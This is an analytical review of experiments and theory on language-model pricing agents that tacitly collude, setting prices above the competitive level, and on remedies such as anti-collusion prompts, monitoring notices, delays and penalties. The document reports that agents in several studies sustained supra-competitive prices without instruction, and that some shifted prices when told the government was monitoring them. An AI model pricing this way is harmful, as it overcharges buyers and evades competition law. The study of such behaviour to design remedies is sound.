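# Remedies against price collusion by language-model pricing agents: agent design and market rules

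## High prices without an agreement, and how a remedy is scored

A pricing agent is a program that repeatedly sets a seller's price without a human approving each change. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) notes in *AI and collusion* (2026) that airlines, hotels and retailers have priced by algorithm for decades. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made such programs easy to set up because the seller only has to write an instruction in ordinary words, and the model reads the sales records and returns a price. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer report in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing.

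In simulated markets, Fish and colleagues found that two language-model agents working for rival sellers soon charge more than the competitive price, although nobody has told them to coordinate and they cannot exchange messages. Economists call this tacit collusion because the sellers keep prices high without an agreement. Proposed remedies range from adding one sentence to the model's instructions to requiring official approval of pricing software before a firm may use it. To judge them, we need some idea of how the high prices arise and what price would count as competitive.

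### Why nobody has to agree

Suppose two shops sell similar goods at the same high price. If one cuts its price, it takes customers from the other until the other cuts too, and then both sell at the lower price. An owner who expects this, and who cares about next month's income as well as today's, keeps the price high. The other owner does the same for the same reason, so the price stays high without an agreement. Prices can also rise without an agreement, when one shop tries a higher price and its rival follows instead of undercutting.

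Pricing agents have what they need to behave like the two owners. They are instructed to maximise long-run profit, they see the rival's price every period, and they can respond immediately to a price cut. Fish and colleagues also found evidence that concern about price wars in the agents' written plans helps keep prices up.

Competition law mostly does not reach high prices set without an agreement, because the authorities have to prove an agreement. In *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, reminded antitrust lawyers in May 2026 that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against cartels, requires a meeting of the minds. He cited two suits over hotel pricing software that courts dismissed, chiefly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the competing defendants. His concern is software that pools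 rivals' confidential data. If two firms feed unpublished prices into one model, each understanding that the other will rely on the output, he would start his antitrust analysis there. That starting point is missing when two agents only read each other's posted prices. Glad also warned that "The model did it" is not a compliance programme, but that warning concerns who is responsible for an agreement, and the authorities would still have to prove that one existed.

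British law has much the same shape, with an exception. The CMA works with four scenarios from the legal scholars Ezrachi and Stucke:

- Sellers agree to fix prices and let software carry out the deal, as two poster sellers on Amazon did in a 2016 case. This is plainly illegal.
- Sellers pass confidential information to each other through a shared software supplier, which can also be illegal.
- Each seller runs software that reacts predictably, following price rises and punishing cuts. The prohibition in the Competition Act 1998 applies only so far as this amounts to an agreement or a "concerted practice".
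- Each seller hands pricing to an advanced system that learns to coordinate with no human intending it.

The exception is the market investigation, in which the CMA may be able to remedy coordination without establishing whether the firms had reached an understanding.

Whether the law should reach further is disputed. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues (2026) argue that the law tolerates tacit collusion among humans because humans seldom manage it and courts can hardly verify it, not because it is harmless. They are answering the objection that a manager may lawfully watch a rival's prices and respond to them, so a ban on software that does the same would hold machines to a stricter standard than people. Their account of the law's reasons seems right, but it helps their case only if tacit collusion is easy for language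 models, and the evidence on that comes from simulations. Regulators also cannot simply forbid high prices, since prices can be high for innocent reasons.

Sellers' intent is no better a guide to whether they are overcharging. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who asks ChatGPT whether it might lead him to collude with other sellers, and ChatGPT answers that it will not. He and his competitors could then all act in good faith and still overcharge their customers.

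Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal connotations. Fish and colleagues, like most of the experimental literature, use it in the economists' broad sense, to mean prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without human design.

### The standard test market

Fish and colleagues took their market from Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, who used it in 2020 to show that Q-learning, an older trial-and-error method, can learn to keep prices high. Several later experiments with language models used the same market.

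Two firms each sell one product, which costs 1 per unit to make. In every period both set a price at the same moment, customers respond, and both firms then learn the two prices. Firm 1 sells

$$q_1 = 100\cdot\frac{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

units, and firm 2's demand has the same form. Economists call this logit demand. One can picture 100 customers who each buy from firm 1, buy from firm 2 or go home with nothing. The number $a=2$ is the appeal of either product and $a_0=0$ the appeal of buying nothing. The number $\mu=0.25$ measures how different the products are in customers' eyes: the larger it is, the fewer customers a price cut wins. Profit is $(p_1-1)\,q_1$.

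Two prices serve as benchmarks, and Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives both. Take one firm, hold the rival's price fixed, and find the price at which a small change no longer raises the firm's profit. With $s$ for the firm's share of the 100 customers, the answer is

$$p = 1+\frac{\mu}{1-s}.$$

When both firms satisfy this equation, each charges 1.473, sells 47.1 units and earns 22.30. The competitive benchmark is this price of 1.473, called the Nash price, at which neither firm can gain by changing only its own price in a single round. Prices and profits above the Nash level are called "supra-competitive".

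Now let one owner control both products. A price cut on one of them takes customers from the other, and the owner counts that loss. The condition becomes

$$p = 1+\frac{\mu}{1-2s},$$

which gives the monopoly price of 1.925. Each product then sells only 36.5 units but earns 33.75, the most that the two sellers can jointly make.

The formula also shows why separate firms would not stay at the monopoly price of 1.925 if they met only once. A firm that cuts its price to 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.925 raises its own profit from 33.75 to about 41 and lowers its rival's to about 20. The cut can be unprofitable overall only if the firms expect later rounds.

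### What GPT-4 did, and how far the wording mattered

The original experiment ran in December 2023 and January 2024 with GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced, so its numbers are out of date. Fish and colleagues first tested five models, each as the only seller in a market. Only GPT-4 found the monopoly price, and it did so in all three runs. In the two-seller market, each agent received its unit cost, a price ceiling, the prices of the last 100 periods with its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself in the previous period. It did not receive the demand formula and was not told that its rival was a program.

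The researchers compared two versions of the prompt, P1 and P2. Both made long-run profit the top priority and asked the agent to explore different pricing strategies. P1 then repeated the point about profit with the line "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 allowed risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". The researchers ran each version 21 times for 300 periods, gave both sellers the same prompt, and counted only the last 50 periods towards the result.

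Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, though neither prompt mentions coordination, retaliation or price wars. The average price was 1.689 under P2. Prices were clearly higher under P1, exceeding the monopoly price in some runs, and total profits came close to the monopoly level.

P2 worked by emphasizing a fact about demand that P1 agents could already state. Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether a price below the competitor's would typically sell more, and P1 agents answered yes 20 times out of 20. In a further 21 runs, one seller used P1 and the other P2. Prices again stayed above Nash, and the P2 seller charged less and earned more than its rival.

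The contrast between P1 and P2 shows that two harmless-looking sentences can change prices substantially, so a remedy tested under only one wording may owe its success to that wording. Garra therefore tests each of his remedies under both prompts.

Newer models show the same tendency to varying degrees. Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, again with 21 runs, and found an average price of 1.79 and an average profit of 27.19. Garra's runs with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, produced lower prices, with 76% of the P1 runs ending above the Nash price and the P2 average falling below it. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) used four sellers instead of two and the cheapest current model from each provider, running each line-up 20 times for 200 periods. When all four sellers used the same provider's model, they captured 79% of the extra profit available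 to a monopolist with Claude, 72% with Gemini, 24% with DeepSeek and none with GPT.

A baseline applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and way of connecting them to the market. Bichler and colleagues studied a harsher market in which the cheaper seller takes every customer. Agents that posted a price each period from the raw price history, including rivals' prices, could keep prices high. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits, and from time to time chose a range of prices with a probability for each, drifted towards the competitive level.

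### Two measures, and why a remedy needs both

Researchers express results on a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is monopoly. There are two such scales. The collusion index uses prices:

$$\text{collusion index}=\frac{\text{average price}-\text{Nash price}}{\text{monopoly price}-\text{Nash price}}$$

The profit gain is calculated like the collusion index, but with profits instead of prices. Suppose both sellers charge 1.70. The collusion index is (1.70 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473), or 0.50. Each seller makes 30.42 at that price, so the profit gain is (30.42 − 22.30) / (33.75 − 22.30), or 0.71. Half of the full price increase therefore produces about 70% of the full profit increase. The table shows results for some other prices, calculated from the demand formula.

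| Price both sellers charge | Profit per seller | Collusion index | Profit gain | Customers (of 100) who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 14.56 | −0.38 | −0.68 | 3 |
| 1.473 (Nash) | 22.30 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1.70 | 30.42 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 13 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 33.75 | 1 | 1 | 27 |
| 2.35 | 22.30 | 1.94 | 0.00 | 67 |

In the row for 2.35, so many customers have left that the sellers earn exactly what they would under competition, and the profit gain is zero. Someone who looked only at profits would conclude that the market was healthy, even though the remaining buyers pay about 60% more than the Nash price and two thirds of the customers go without.

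Profits can be low even when prices are high. Lee's GPT sellers captured none of the monopoly profit because their prices had drifted above the monopoly level and never settled, so Lee reports a price index alongside the profit index. In one experiment by Riemer and colleagues, with a small DeepSeek model and 20 runs, an instruction to avoid collusion cut the profit gain from 0.44 to 0.19 while the average price rose from 1.67 to 1.90.

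Uneven prices also make the two measures diverge. The GPT-5.2 figures above give a collusion index of 0.70 but a profit gain of only 0.43. Had both sellers charged 1.79 in every period, each would have earned about 32.5 instead of 27.19. Sellers lose profit when their prices differ from each other, swing over time or overshoot in some runs, and an average price does not show these losses.

Garra uses Δ for the index based on prices, while Lee and Riemer and colleagues use it for the one based on profits, so Garra's Δ values are not directly comparable with theirs.

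The benchmarks depend on who is in the market. With four sellers and otherwise the same demand, Lee calculates a Nash price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05, so a price of 1.47, which is competitive with two sellers, is above the competitive level with four. If a remedy adds a seller, the benchmarks must be recalculated to include that seller, or the remedy will seem more effective than it is.

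Prices below the Nash level benefit buyers while they last, but they give firms a reason to abandon the agents that set them. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, report an anti-collusion instruction that drove prices to between 1.03 and 1.05, close to cost. In the standard market, if both sellers charge 1.05, each earns about 2.5, and either could earn about 8 by raising only its own price to 1.33. A firm therefore has good reason to rewrite the instruction or switch the agent off. Garra similarly argues that prices below the benchmark may reflect excessive competitive pressure and are not necessarily what a regulator should aim for.

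A low average can also hide runs with high prices. In Garra's unregulated P2 markets, the mean price was below the Nash price, but 29% of the runs were above it. A report on any remedy should therefore include the share of runs above the Nash price alongside the averages.

### Where a remedy can act

Most of the points where someone could intervene fall within a single period of the simulated market. The seller writes the agent's instructions and can change them quickly. The CMA already suggests that firms using language models consider adding explicit anti-collusion constraints and stress-testing their prompts. The model's developer, or a firm with access to its internals, can train the model further or adjust its internal activations while it runs. A platform or software supplier could withhold, delay or make less precise the information the agent receives, especially the rival's past prices.

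When the agent sets its price, a rule could limit how often, when, or in which direction sellers may change prices, which would alter how fast one seller can respond to another. Customers' choices then depend on the set of competitors, which can change with a new entrant, a different mix of models, or a platform that decides which sellers its visitors see. After the sales, a fine or damages award that grows with the overcharge makes a high price less profitable, and the agent can respond to the lower profit in its figures even if nobody has explained the rule to it.

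Checks take place outside this cycle. Before a firm deploys an agent, an authority could run it in test markets and approve or refuse it based on the prices it sets. Once the agent is in use, an auditor could examine its price record, or the agent itself, for signs that it is not competing.

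## What the theory of repeated competition says a remedy must change

Whether a price cut is profitable depends on how much the seller gains before its rival responds, how much it loses afterwards, and how much it values future profit. Economists write this as an inequality, and a remedy that changes one of its terms can make a high price harder to sustain.

### The patience threshold

The simplest strategy that can sustain a high price is "grim trigger", in which each seller charges the high price until one of them cuts it, then charges the Nash price forever. The threat is believable because neither seller can gain by changing its price while the other charges the Nash price.

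Write $\pi_C$ for a seller's profit per period while both hold the high price, $\pi_D$ for its profit in the period when it cuts, and $\pi_N$ for its profit at the Nash price. Its patience $\delta$ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that it puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. With $\delta=0.9$, a profit of 100 next period is worth 90 now, and 100 the period after that is worth 81. A seller that never cuts earns $\pi_C(1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots)=\pi_C/(1-\delta)$. A seller that cuts now earns $\pi_D$ once and $\pi_N$ ever after, which comes to $\pi_D+\delta\pi_N/(1-\delta)$. Holding the price is at least as good as cutting when

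$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{\pi_D-\pi_C}{\pi_D-\pi_N}.$$

In the standard duopoly, the cut to 1.66 is the most profitable reply to a rival at the monopoly price of 1.925. It gains the seller about 7.4 once and costs it 11.45 in every later period. The threshold is (41.2 − 33.75) / (41.2 − 22.3), or about 0.39. This is low enough that a seller that values next period's profit at only 40% of today's exceeds it.

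The same calculation works for any other price the sellers might hold. The last column assumes the rival takes five periods to respond to a price cut.

| Price both sellers hold | Profit from holding | Best cut | Profit in the period of the cut | Patience needed | Patience needed with a five-period delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 23.4 | 1.48 | 23.4 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| 1.60 | 27.2 | 1.53 | 27.8 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
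| 1.70 | 30.4 | 1.57 | 32.1 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| 1.80 | 32.7 | 1.61 | 36.4 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 33.75 | 1.66 | 41.2 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The threshold shrinks towards zero as the price approaches the Nash level, because undercutting a price only slightly above that level gains a seller almost nothing. A remedy that raises the threshold for 1.925 above the sellers' patience may therefore not restore competition, since the sellers may be able to settle at 1.80 or 1.70 instead.

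The inequality gives the prices that can last once both sellers charge them. It does not determine which prices they will charge, because charging the Nash price forever is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are. It also does not explain how two sellers come to charge 1.925 in the first place.

### Delay, penalties and extra customers

Suppose the rival notices or answers a cut only after $k$ periods. The cutter then collects $\pi_D$ for $k$ periods before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes $\delta^k\ge 0.39$. With $k=5$ the sellers need patience of at least 0.83. A platform can lengthen this delay by publishing prices late. Rules on how often sellers may change their prices can also lengthen it, and some are already in force.

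Pricing software has short periods, so a delay of many periods may still be too brief to make a price cut profitable. At a patience of 0.95 per period, the monopoly price survives even if rivals take 18 periods to respond to a cut. For a firm that values 100 in a year's time at 90 today, a cut would have to go unanswered for almost nine years before it became profitable. Delay therefore breaks the condition for collusion only if something else makes the seller impatient, such as the prospect that the product will soon be obsolete or an instruction to the agent to consider only this month's profit.

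Penalties lower $\pi_C$. If an authority catches the sellers one period in ten and fines each of them 50, the expected penalty is 5 per period. If the sellers owe it only while both hold the high price, holding is worth 28.75 and the threshold rises from 0.39 to about 0.66. At an expected penalty of 11.45, which is everything the sellers gain over competition, the threshold reaches 1 and no amount of patience can sustain the high price. These figures assume that a seller who cuts its price is exempt for that period. The cutter's price of 1.66 is still above the Nash price, however, and if the authority penalizes the cutter too, an expected penalty of 5 raises the threshold only to 0.53.

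A flat penalty can deter a small overcharge but leave a large one in place. Two sellers at 1.60 would earn 22.2 after paying a penalty of 5, slightly less than under competition, so they have no reason to hold that price. Two sellers at 1.925 would still earn well more than under competition, and 1.925 remains their most profitable price. In Harrington's model of cartels, as Garra summarises it, fixed fines alone do not change the price a cartel settles on, while damages that grow with the overcharge lower it.

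A platform can raise $\pi_D$ by sending extra customers to the seller that lowers its price. If that added a fifth to the seller's sales, the cut would earn 49.4 and the threshold would be 0.58. But a platform that always rewards low prices also intensifies ordinary competition, which is the punishment for undercutting. If the Nash profit fell from 22.3 to 10, the threshold would drop back to 0.40, and the extra customers would have had almost no effect. Any remedy that sharpens competition faces this problem, and only a calculation for the particular market can determine which effect is larger.

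In this calculation, adding sellers makes collusion harder to sustain. With four sellers and otherwise the same demand, the Nash profit falls to about 8, which makes the punishment for cutting the price harsher. But a seller that cuts its price now takes customers from three rivals at once and earns 35.5, compared with 20.1 if it holds the price. The larger gain from cutting outweighs the harsher punishment, so the threshold for the monopoly price rises to 0.56.

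### Sellers who differ in patience or in what they see

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* contains a small model in which the two sellers differ, unlike those discussed so far. They have the same costs, and each one's sales fall linearly as its own price rises and increase as its rival's price rises. Each can charge only the high price or the Nash price, and both play grim trigger.

The model's first proposition is that the pair can hold a given high price if and only if each seller's patience reaches the threshold for that price, so a patient seller cannot make up for an impatient one. The threshold rises with the price. By the table's figures, a seller with patience 0.95 and one with patience 0.20 could hold a price of 1.70 but not 1.80.

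This model understates the gain from undercutting because it lets a seller cut only to the Nash price. In the standard duopoly, a cut from 1.925 to 1.473 would earn about 36.8, which is less than the best reply earns. The formula would therefore give a threshold discount factor of 0.21, when the true one is 0.39. The comparison between patient and impatient sellers still holds.

The paper presents this as an argument for diversity among pricing agents, which seems to me to claim slightly too much.

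In the model, the impatient seller's low patience alone lowers the prices the mixed pair can sustain. The gap in patience between the two sellers has no separate effect, since two sellers at 0.20 can sustain exactly the same prices. Diversity therefore helps only when it brings in a seller that cares less about the future. The model also predicts that a pair can sustain only the Nash price if one seller has no patience at all. In the paper's experiments, such mixed pairs charged less than patient pairs but still more than Nash.

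The second proposition concerns what the sellers can see. Suppose a rival detects a cut with probability $\rho$ and never raises a false alarm. A cutter that escapes detection goes back to the high price as if nothing had happened. The threshold becomes

$$\frac{\pi_D-\pi_C}{\pi_D-\pi_C+\rho\,(\pi_C-\pi_N)}.$$

With the standard duopoly's profits and the most profitable price cut, the patience threshold is 0.39 when the rival always notices the cut, 0.56 when it notices half the time and 0.87 when it notices one cut in ten. At $\rho=0$, no patience below 1 is enough to sustain collusion. Each seller's threshold depends on its rival's $\rho$, so a seller with good data has a reason to cut its price if its rival is poorly informed and will probably miss the cut. Hiding prices from one seller can therefore be enough to end the collusion.

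It is less obvious how far $\rho$ falls when a platform hides prices, because a seller that cannot see its rival's price still sees its own sales. In the standard duopoly, a price cut from 1.925 to 1.66 reduces the other seller's sales from 36.5 to 21.6 units. Demand in that market has no random element, so the other seller can infer the cut from the drop in its sales. Hiding prices protects a seller that cuts its price only if its rival's sales fluctuate enough for other reasons to mask the loss.

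### Do language models punish price cuts?

All of this assumes that sellers avoid cutting prices because they expect retaliation. Fish and colleagues looked for signs of that in the prices and the agents' notes from their GPT-4 runs.

Fish and colleagues used prices from periods 101 to 300 to estimate how an agent's price depends on its own and its rival's prices one period earlier. Under P1, the prompt that repeated the point about profit, a 0.10 increase in the rival's price was associated with an increase of about 0.010 in the agent's price in the next period. Under P2, the prompt that mentioned undercutting, the increase was 0.002, with only weak evidence that it differs from zero. Agents also stuck to their own previous prices, more so under P1, so any response faded over several periods. They take this as consistent with a reward-punishment strategy, in which a seller keeps its price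 high while the rival does and cuts for a time after the rival cuts.

The response is small, however. If the P1 estimates applied to a cut from 1.925 to 1.66, the rival would lower its price by less than 0.03 in the next period, and about half of that reduction would disappear with each further period. By the demand formula, a seller that cut once and then returned to 1.925 would gain 7.4 from the cut and then lose about 2.6 in total, so the cut would be profitable. The rival may react more sharply to a large cut than these estimates suggest, because they average over everyday price movements.

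The direction of the response proves little either. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that a seller maximising only its current profit also lowers its price when its rival does, because its best reply is now lower. In the standard duopoly, at prices between the Nash and monopoly levels, the best reply falls by 0.36 to 0.44 for each unit the rival cuts. They ran Fish and colleagues' set-up with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and told it to maximise profit in the current period only. Such an agent has no reason to punish its rival, yet the same regression gave a coefficient of 0.21, twice GPT-4's under P1.

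The notes provide better evidence, because Fish and colleagues changed them and measured the effect on prices. They took three sentences about avoiding price wars from the plans of P1 agents. In each trial, they reset one of the 42 original runs to an early period (2 to 13), replaced one agent's plan with one of these sentences, deleted its other notes and let it set a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices were on average 0.039 higher than in the original runs. For comparison, the monopoly markup over cost was 0.925. The rise was 0.058 for P2 agents and 0.020 for P1 agents. Fish and colleagues interpret the smaller rise for P1 agents as a sign that they were already inclined to avoid price wars.

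Deleting the other notes might have raised prices by itself. But in a second test, with the same deletions but sentences about undercutting, prices fell by 0.038, which makes that less likely. The agent's notes to itself do affect its price. However, the effect is modest, it comes from the first few periods of each run, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. The test also cannot show that a price war would have followed a cut, because an agent can expect retaliation from a rival that would never retaliate.

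### Forcing a cut

To test directly how one seller responds to another's price cut, Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to lower its price by 10% for one period, and compared the other agent's next price in the copy and the original.

Only one of the nine prompted models tested at pricing, GPT-5.2, punished a rival's price cut. In eight sessions of 100 periods, run at high reasoning effort with prompt P1, it matched the cut in full, whereas a seller maximising current profit would have lowered its price by only 0.37 for each unit of the cut. But only two of the eight sessions settled at prices resembling a cartel's. One settled far above the monopoly price, where the sellers earned 39% less than under competition, and average profit across all eight was not reliably above the Nash level.

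The other models' prices mostly did not depend on what the rival did. They did depend on the units. Multiplying every cost and price by ten, as if the currency had changed, leaves the economics of the market the same, but it shifted prices relative to the Nash and monopoly benchmarks in six of seven comparisons with open models. An agent would behave this way if it picked a familiar-looking number or a fixed markup, but not if it were deterred by the threat of a price war.

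Mentions of price wars were a poor guide to whether a model would retaliate. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46% of its responses, and open models did so in up to 16% of theirs but did not retaliate. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, likewise found across nine models that how much a model colluded did not reliably match how faithfully its written reasoning reflected its behaviour.

Agents that charge the same price can respond differently when a rival cuts its price. Tran and Yu trained copies of a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against a rival that always copied the model's last price, and trained other copies against a rival that kept undercutting. When paired with their own kind, both kinds charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the Nash profit. The first kind ignored a price cut, so cutting the price was profitable. The second kind matched it, and in four of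 nine training runs that was enough to make a 10% cut unprofitable.

Researchers had long treated punishment as established for Q-learning, but that is now disputed too. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) confirms that the standard test, a price cut lasting one period, loses money in 92% of pairs. But it also finds that the best possible deviation against each partner's fixed strategy gains 17.5% on average. A forced price increase sets off the same "retaliation" as a cut, which is hard to explain if the retaliation is punishment for cheating. On this account, prices stay high because the algorithms never try the deviation that would be profitable.

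### What a habit would mean for remedies

If a model sets high prices out of habit, several remedies have little or no effect. Delaying rivals' responses to a price cut does nothing if they would not have responded, and hiding their prices matters little if the agent ignores them. Sending extra customers to a cheaper seller or penalizing high prices can still work, but only if the agent tries a lower price and notices that it earns more. Instructions that encourage the agent to experiment, further training, or a competitor that undercuts it would be more promising, because each acts directly on the habit.

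GPT-5.2 is the exception, and in one session its response to price cuts also depended on whether it was told to value future profit, as the theory predicts. Tran and Yu took one of its two cartel-like sessions, kept the prices and the agents' notes, and changed only the objective, from long-run profit to profit in the current period. The notes still contained a plan to match price cuts, but over four forced cuts the rival now followed by only 0.40 per unit, about what a seller with no interest in future profit would do. A firm could therefore make such an agent more or less patient by rewriting one sentence in its prompt. This evidence comes from one session of one model, and Tran and Yu did not test other providers' leading models, so nobody yet knows whether GPT-5.2 is unusual or whether more capable agents will behave the same way. A regulator choosing between remedies could first run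 the forced-cut test on the agents in question, provided it can copy them into a simulated market.

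## Experiments with antitrust instructions in the prompt

Rewriting one sentence about future profit changed how GPT-5.2 responded to a price cut, so a sentence that forbids collusion might change prices too. It would be the easiest remedy to apply, because a firm could add it to the prompt in a minute. Researchers have tested this in the standard duopoly, with conflicting results. The average price rose by 14% with a small DeepSeek model but fell by more than half, almost to cost, with GPT-5-mini.

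### A small model that charged more

The price rise comes from *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*. Riemer and colleagues ran both sellers on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that learned to reason by imitating the output of DeepSeek's much larger R1. Both sellers had the same system prompt, the standing instructions that a firm gives its model before any market data. They tested each version of the prompt in 20 runs of 300 periods, and the averages cover all 300. The agents kept no notes and reasoned afresh each period from the record of past prices, sales and profits.

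Riemer and colleagues generated the first entry in the price record themselves, drawing both opening prices at random from within 0.05 of the Nash price. They started the agents near competitive prices to see whether prices would stay there or drift upwards.

The plain prompt made long-run profit the top priority. The antitrust version kept that line and added that it was imperative to "avoid both intentional and tacit collusion with competitors to maintain a competitive market". One longer version added to this a warning that fines could be catastrophic for the business, and another added a Wikipedia passage on how cartels work. For comparison, the researchers also tried a hint that cooperation pays and a direct order to collude. The last column of the table is calculated from the sales figures in the paper.

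| Added to the profit goal | Average price | Profit gain | Customers (of 100) who bought nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.669 | 0.442 | 13 |
| Avoid collusion | 1.900 | 0.188 | 30 |
| Avoid collusion, plus warning about fines | 1.957 | 0.211 | 32 |
| Avoid collusion, plus passage on cartels | 2.068 | 0.013 | 42 |
| Hint that cooperation pays | 1.660 | 0.323 | 13 |
| Order to collude | 1.782 | 0.611 | 17 |

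With the antitrust sentence, buyers paid more and sellers earned less. Two sellers who both charged 1.900 in every period would each earn about 33.7, nearly the monopoly profit. These agents earned 24.4, so their prices must have differed from each other or swung widely. The margin of error implies a spread of about 0.4 between runs, against about 0.15 under the plain prompt, so some runs may have stayed near the competitive price while others went far past the monopoly price. Judging by the margins of error, the rise in price is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall in profit might be. With the passage on cartels, both changes are unlikely to be due to chance.

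Riemer and colleagues suggest "context rot" as the explanation, meaning that a model reasons less well as its instructions fill with extra material. Length alone cannot be the reason, because the order to collude was longer than the antitrust sentence and it raised profits. The passage on cartels was an odd choice because it lists what a cartel must do to succeed, including punishing members who break the agreement and avoiding inspection by the authorities. The agents' profits fell to the competitive level, however, so the passage did not make them better at colluding.

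A more likely explanation is that this model is bad at working out which price best serves a goal. When the researchers asked it to maximise demand, which requires the lowest possible price, it charged 1.839 and sold fewer units than under the plain profit prompt. As the only seller in a market, it earned 72% of the possible profit when its goal was profit and 88% when its goal was demand. The researchers also replaced "price", "profit" and the other business words with letters, in case those words were biasing the model. The average price rose to 2.83, just under the ceiling of 2.89 in the prompt, and each seller sold about five units.

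The model could lower its price when the instruction mentioned price explicitly. When told to minimise the market price, it charged 1.318, well below the Nash price but still clearly above cost. An agent told to "avoid collusion" has to infer that it should lower its price, and this model apparently could not. However, the price-minimising prompt also left out the profit goal, which may explain some of the difference.

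### Telling agents that the government is watching

Riemer and colleagues tried a milder addition with the same model, a notice that the government was monitoring the agent for collusion. The average price was 1.669 without a notice, 1.619 when the notice mentioned the agent's behaviour, 1.716 when it mentioned the agent's thoughts and 1.566 when it mentioned both.

The paper calls the effect marginal. Measured by price, however, the notice about both had a larger effect, cutting the collusion index from 0.43 to 0.21. The evidence for this reduction is weak, because the paper gives two margins of error for the price without a notice, 0.070 in most of its tables and 0.116 in the one on monitoring. The reduction is probably real if the smaller margin is right, but it could be chance if the larger one is.

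The effect also did not carry over to other prompts. When the prompt hinted that cooperation pays, adding the notice about both raised the price from 1.660 to 1.718. The notice about thoughts alone raised it to 1.764 and nearly doubled the profit gain, from 0.32 to 0.62. When the prompt ordered the agents to collude, no notice changed the price by more than 0.035. No one acted on the agents' behavior in any of these runs, so the agents never experienced a consequence.

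### The same words with GPT-5.4

An appendix to the paper reports tests of the same antitrust prompts on GPT-5.4, a far more capable commercial model from OpenAI. Under the plain prompt, it charged 1.554, with a profit gain of 0.202. With the antitrust sentence, it charged 1.474, almost exactly the Nash price of 1.473, and the profit gain was zero. Adding the warning about fines or the passage on cartels made no difference.

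The overcharge was already small, and the fall of 0.08 is only slightly larger than its margin of error of about 0.07. More importantly, the opening prices averaged 1.473 by design, so an agent that took "avoid collusion" to mean "leave the price alone" would produce the same result as one that had worked out the competitive price. The runs differed from each other by about 0.03, and the random opening prices alone would produce differences of about 0.02.

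The sentence apparently prevented a rise, since GPT-5.4's price drifted upwards from the same start without it. Nobody has tested with GPT-5.4 whether the sentence would also bring down a price that is already high. A firm that adds it to an agent already in use would need it to do that.

### GPT-5-mini and a price near cost

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo and colleagues tested an antitrust instruction as a robustness check. They say it simply told the agents to avoid tacit collusion, but not how to do so. The agents ran on GPT-5-mini, a smaller and faster OpenAI model from 2025, and chose their own opening prices. Each condition had five runs of up to 1,000 periods, and a run ended early if the two prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive periods.

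The researchers varied the agents' patience by stating a discount factor in the prompt, 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a short-sighted one. In one condition, both agents were patient but one could not see its rival's past prices.

| Pair of agents | Average price without the instruction | Average price with it |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 2.312 | 1.044 |
| Both short-sighted | 1.046 | 1.033 |
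| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.999 | 1.052 |
| Both patient, one without rival's prices | 2.087 | 1.444 |

For patient pairs, the instruction lowered the price from 2.312 (57% above the competitive level) to 1.044 (29% below it). Keppo and colleagues call the instruction "remarkably effective". The effect was large, but a competent seller would choose neither price. At 2.312, well above the monopoly price, 64 of 100 customers would buy nothing and each seller would earn about 23.9, hardly more than under competition. At 1.044, each would earn about 2.2, a tenth of the competitive profit.

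The second row of the table shows that short-sighted pairs priced near cost even without any mention of collusion, although a seller maximizing only this period's profit should charge the Nash price. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Keppo and colleagues used for their main experiments did charge the Nash price, at 1.472. GPT-5-mini seems to have had two default prices in this market, one very high and one near cost, and to have switched from the high one to the low one when given the antitrust instruction. The low price may come from the textbook case of two sellers with identical products, in which competition drives the price down to cost. That price is wrong for the standard duopoly, where customers see the products as different.

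In the last row, where one seller could not see its rival's prices, the same instruction led to a price of 1.444, close to the Nash price. Prices may fall to cost only when both sellers can see and undercut each other, but five runs with one model are too few to establish this.

### Why the results differ

The table shows the three models on the same scales. The profit gains for GPT-5-mini are calculated as if both sellers charged the average price in every period.

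| Model | Runs per condition | Price without and with the instruction | Collusion index | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 20 | 1.669 → 1.900 | 0.43 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | 1.554 → 1.474 | 0.18 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 2.312 → 1.044 | 1.86 → −0.95 | 0.14 → −1.76 |

The choice of measure can hide the conflict between the results, but it does not explain it. The profit gain fell with all three models, while prices moved in opposite directions.

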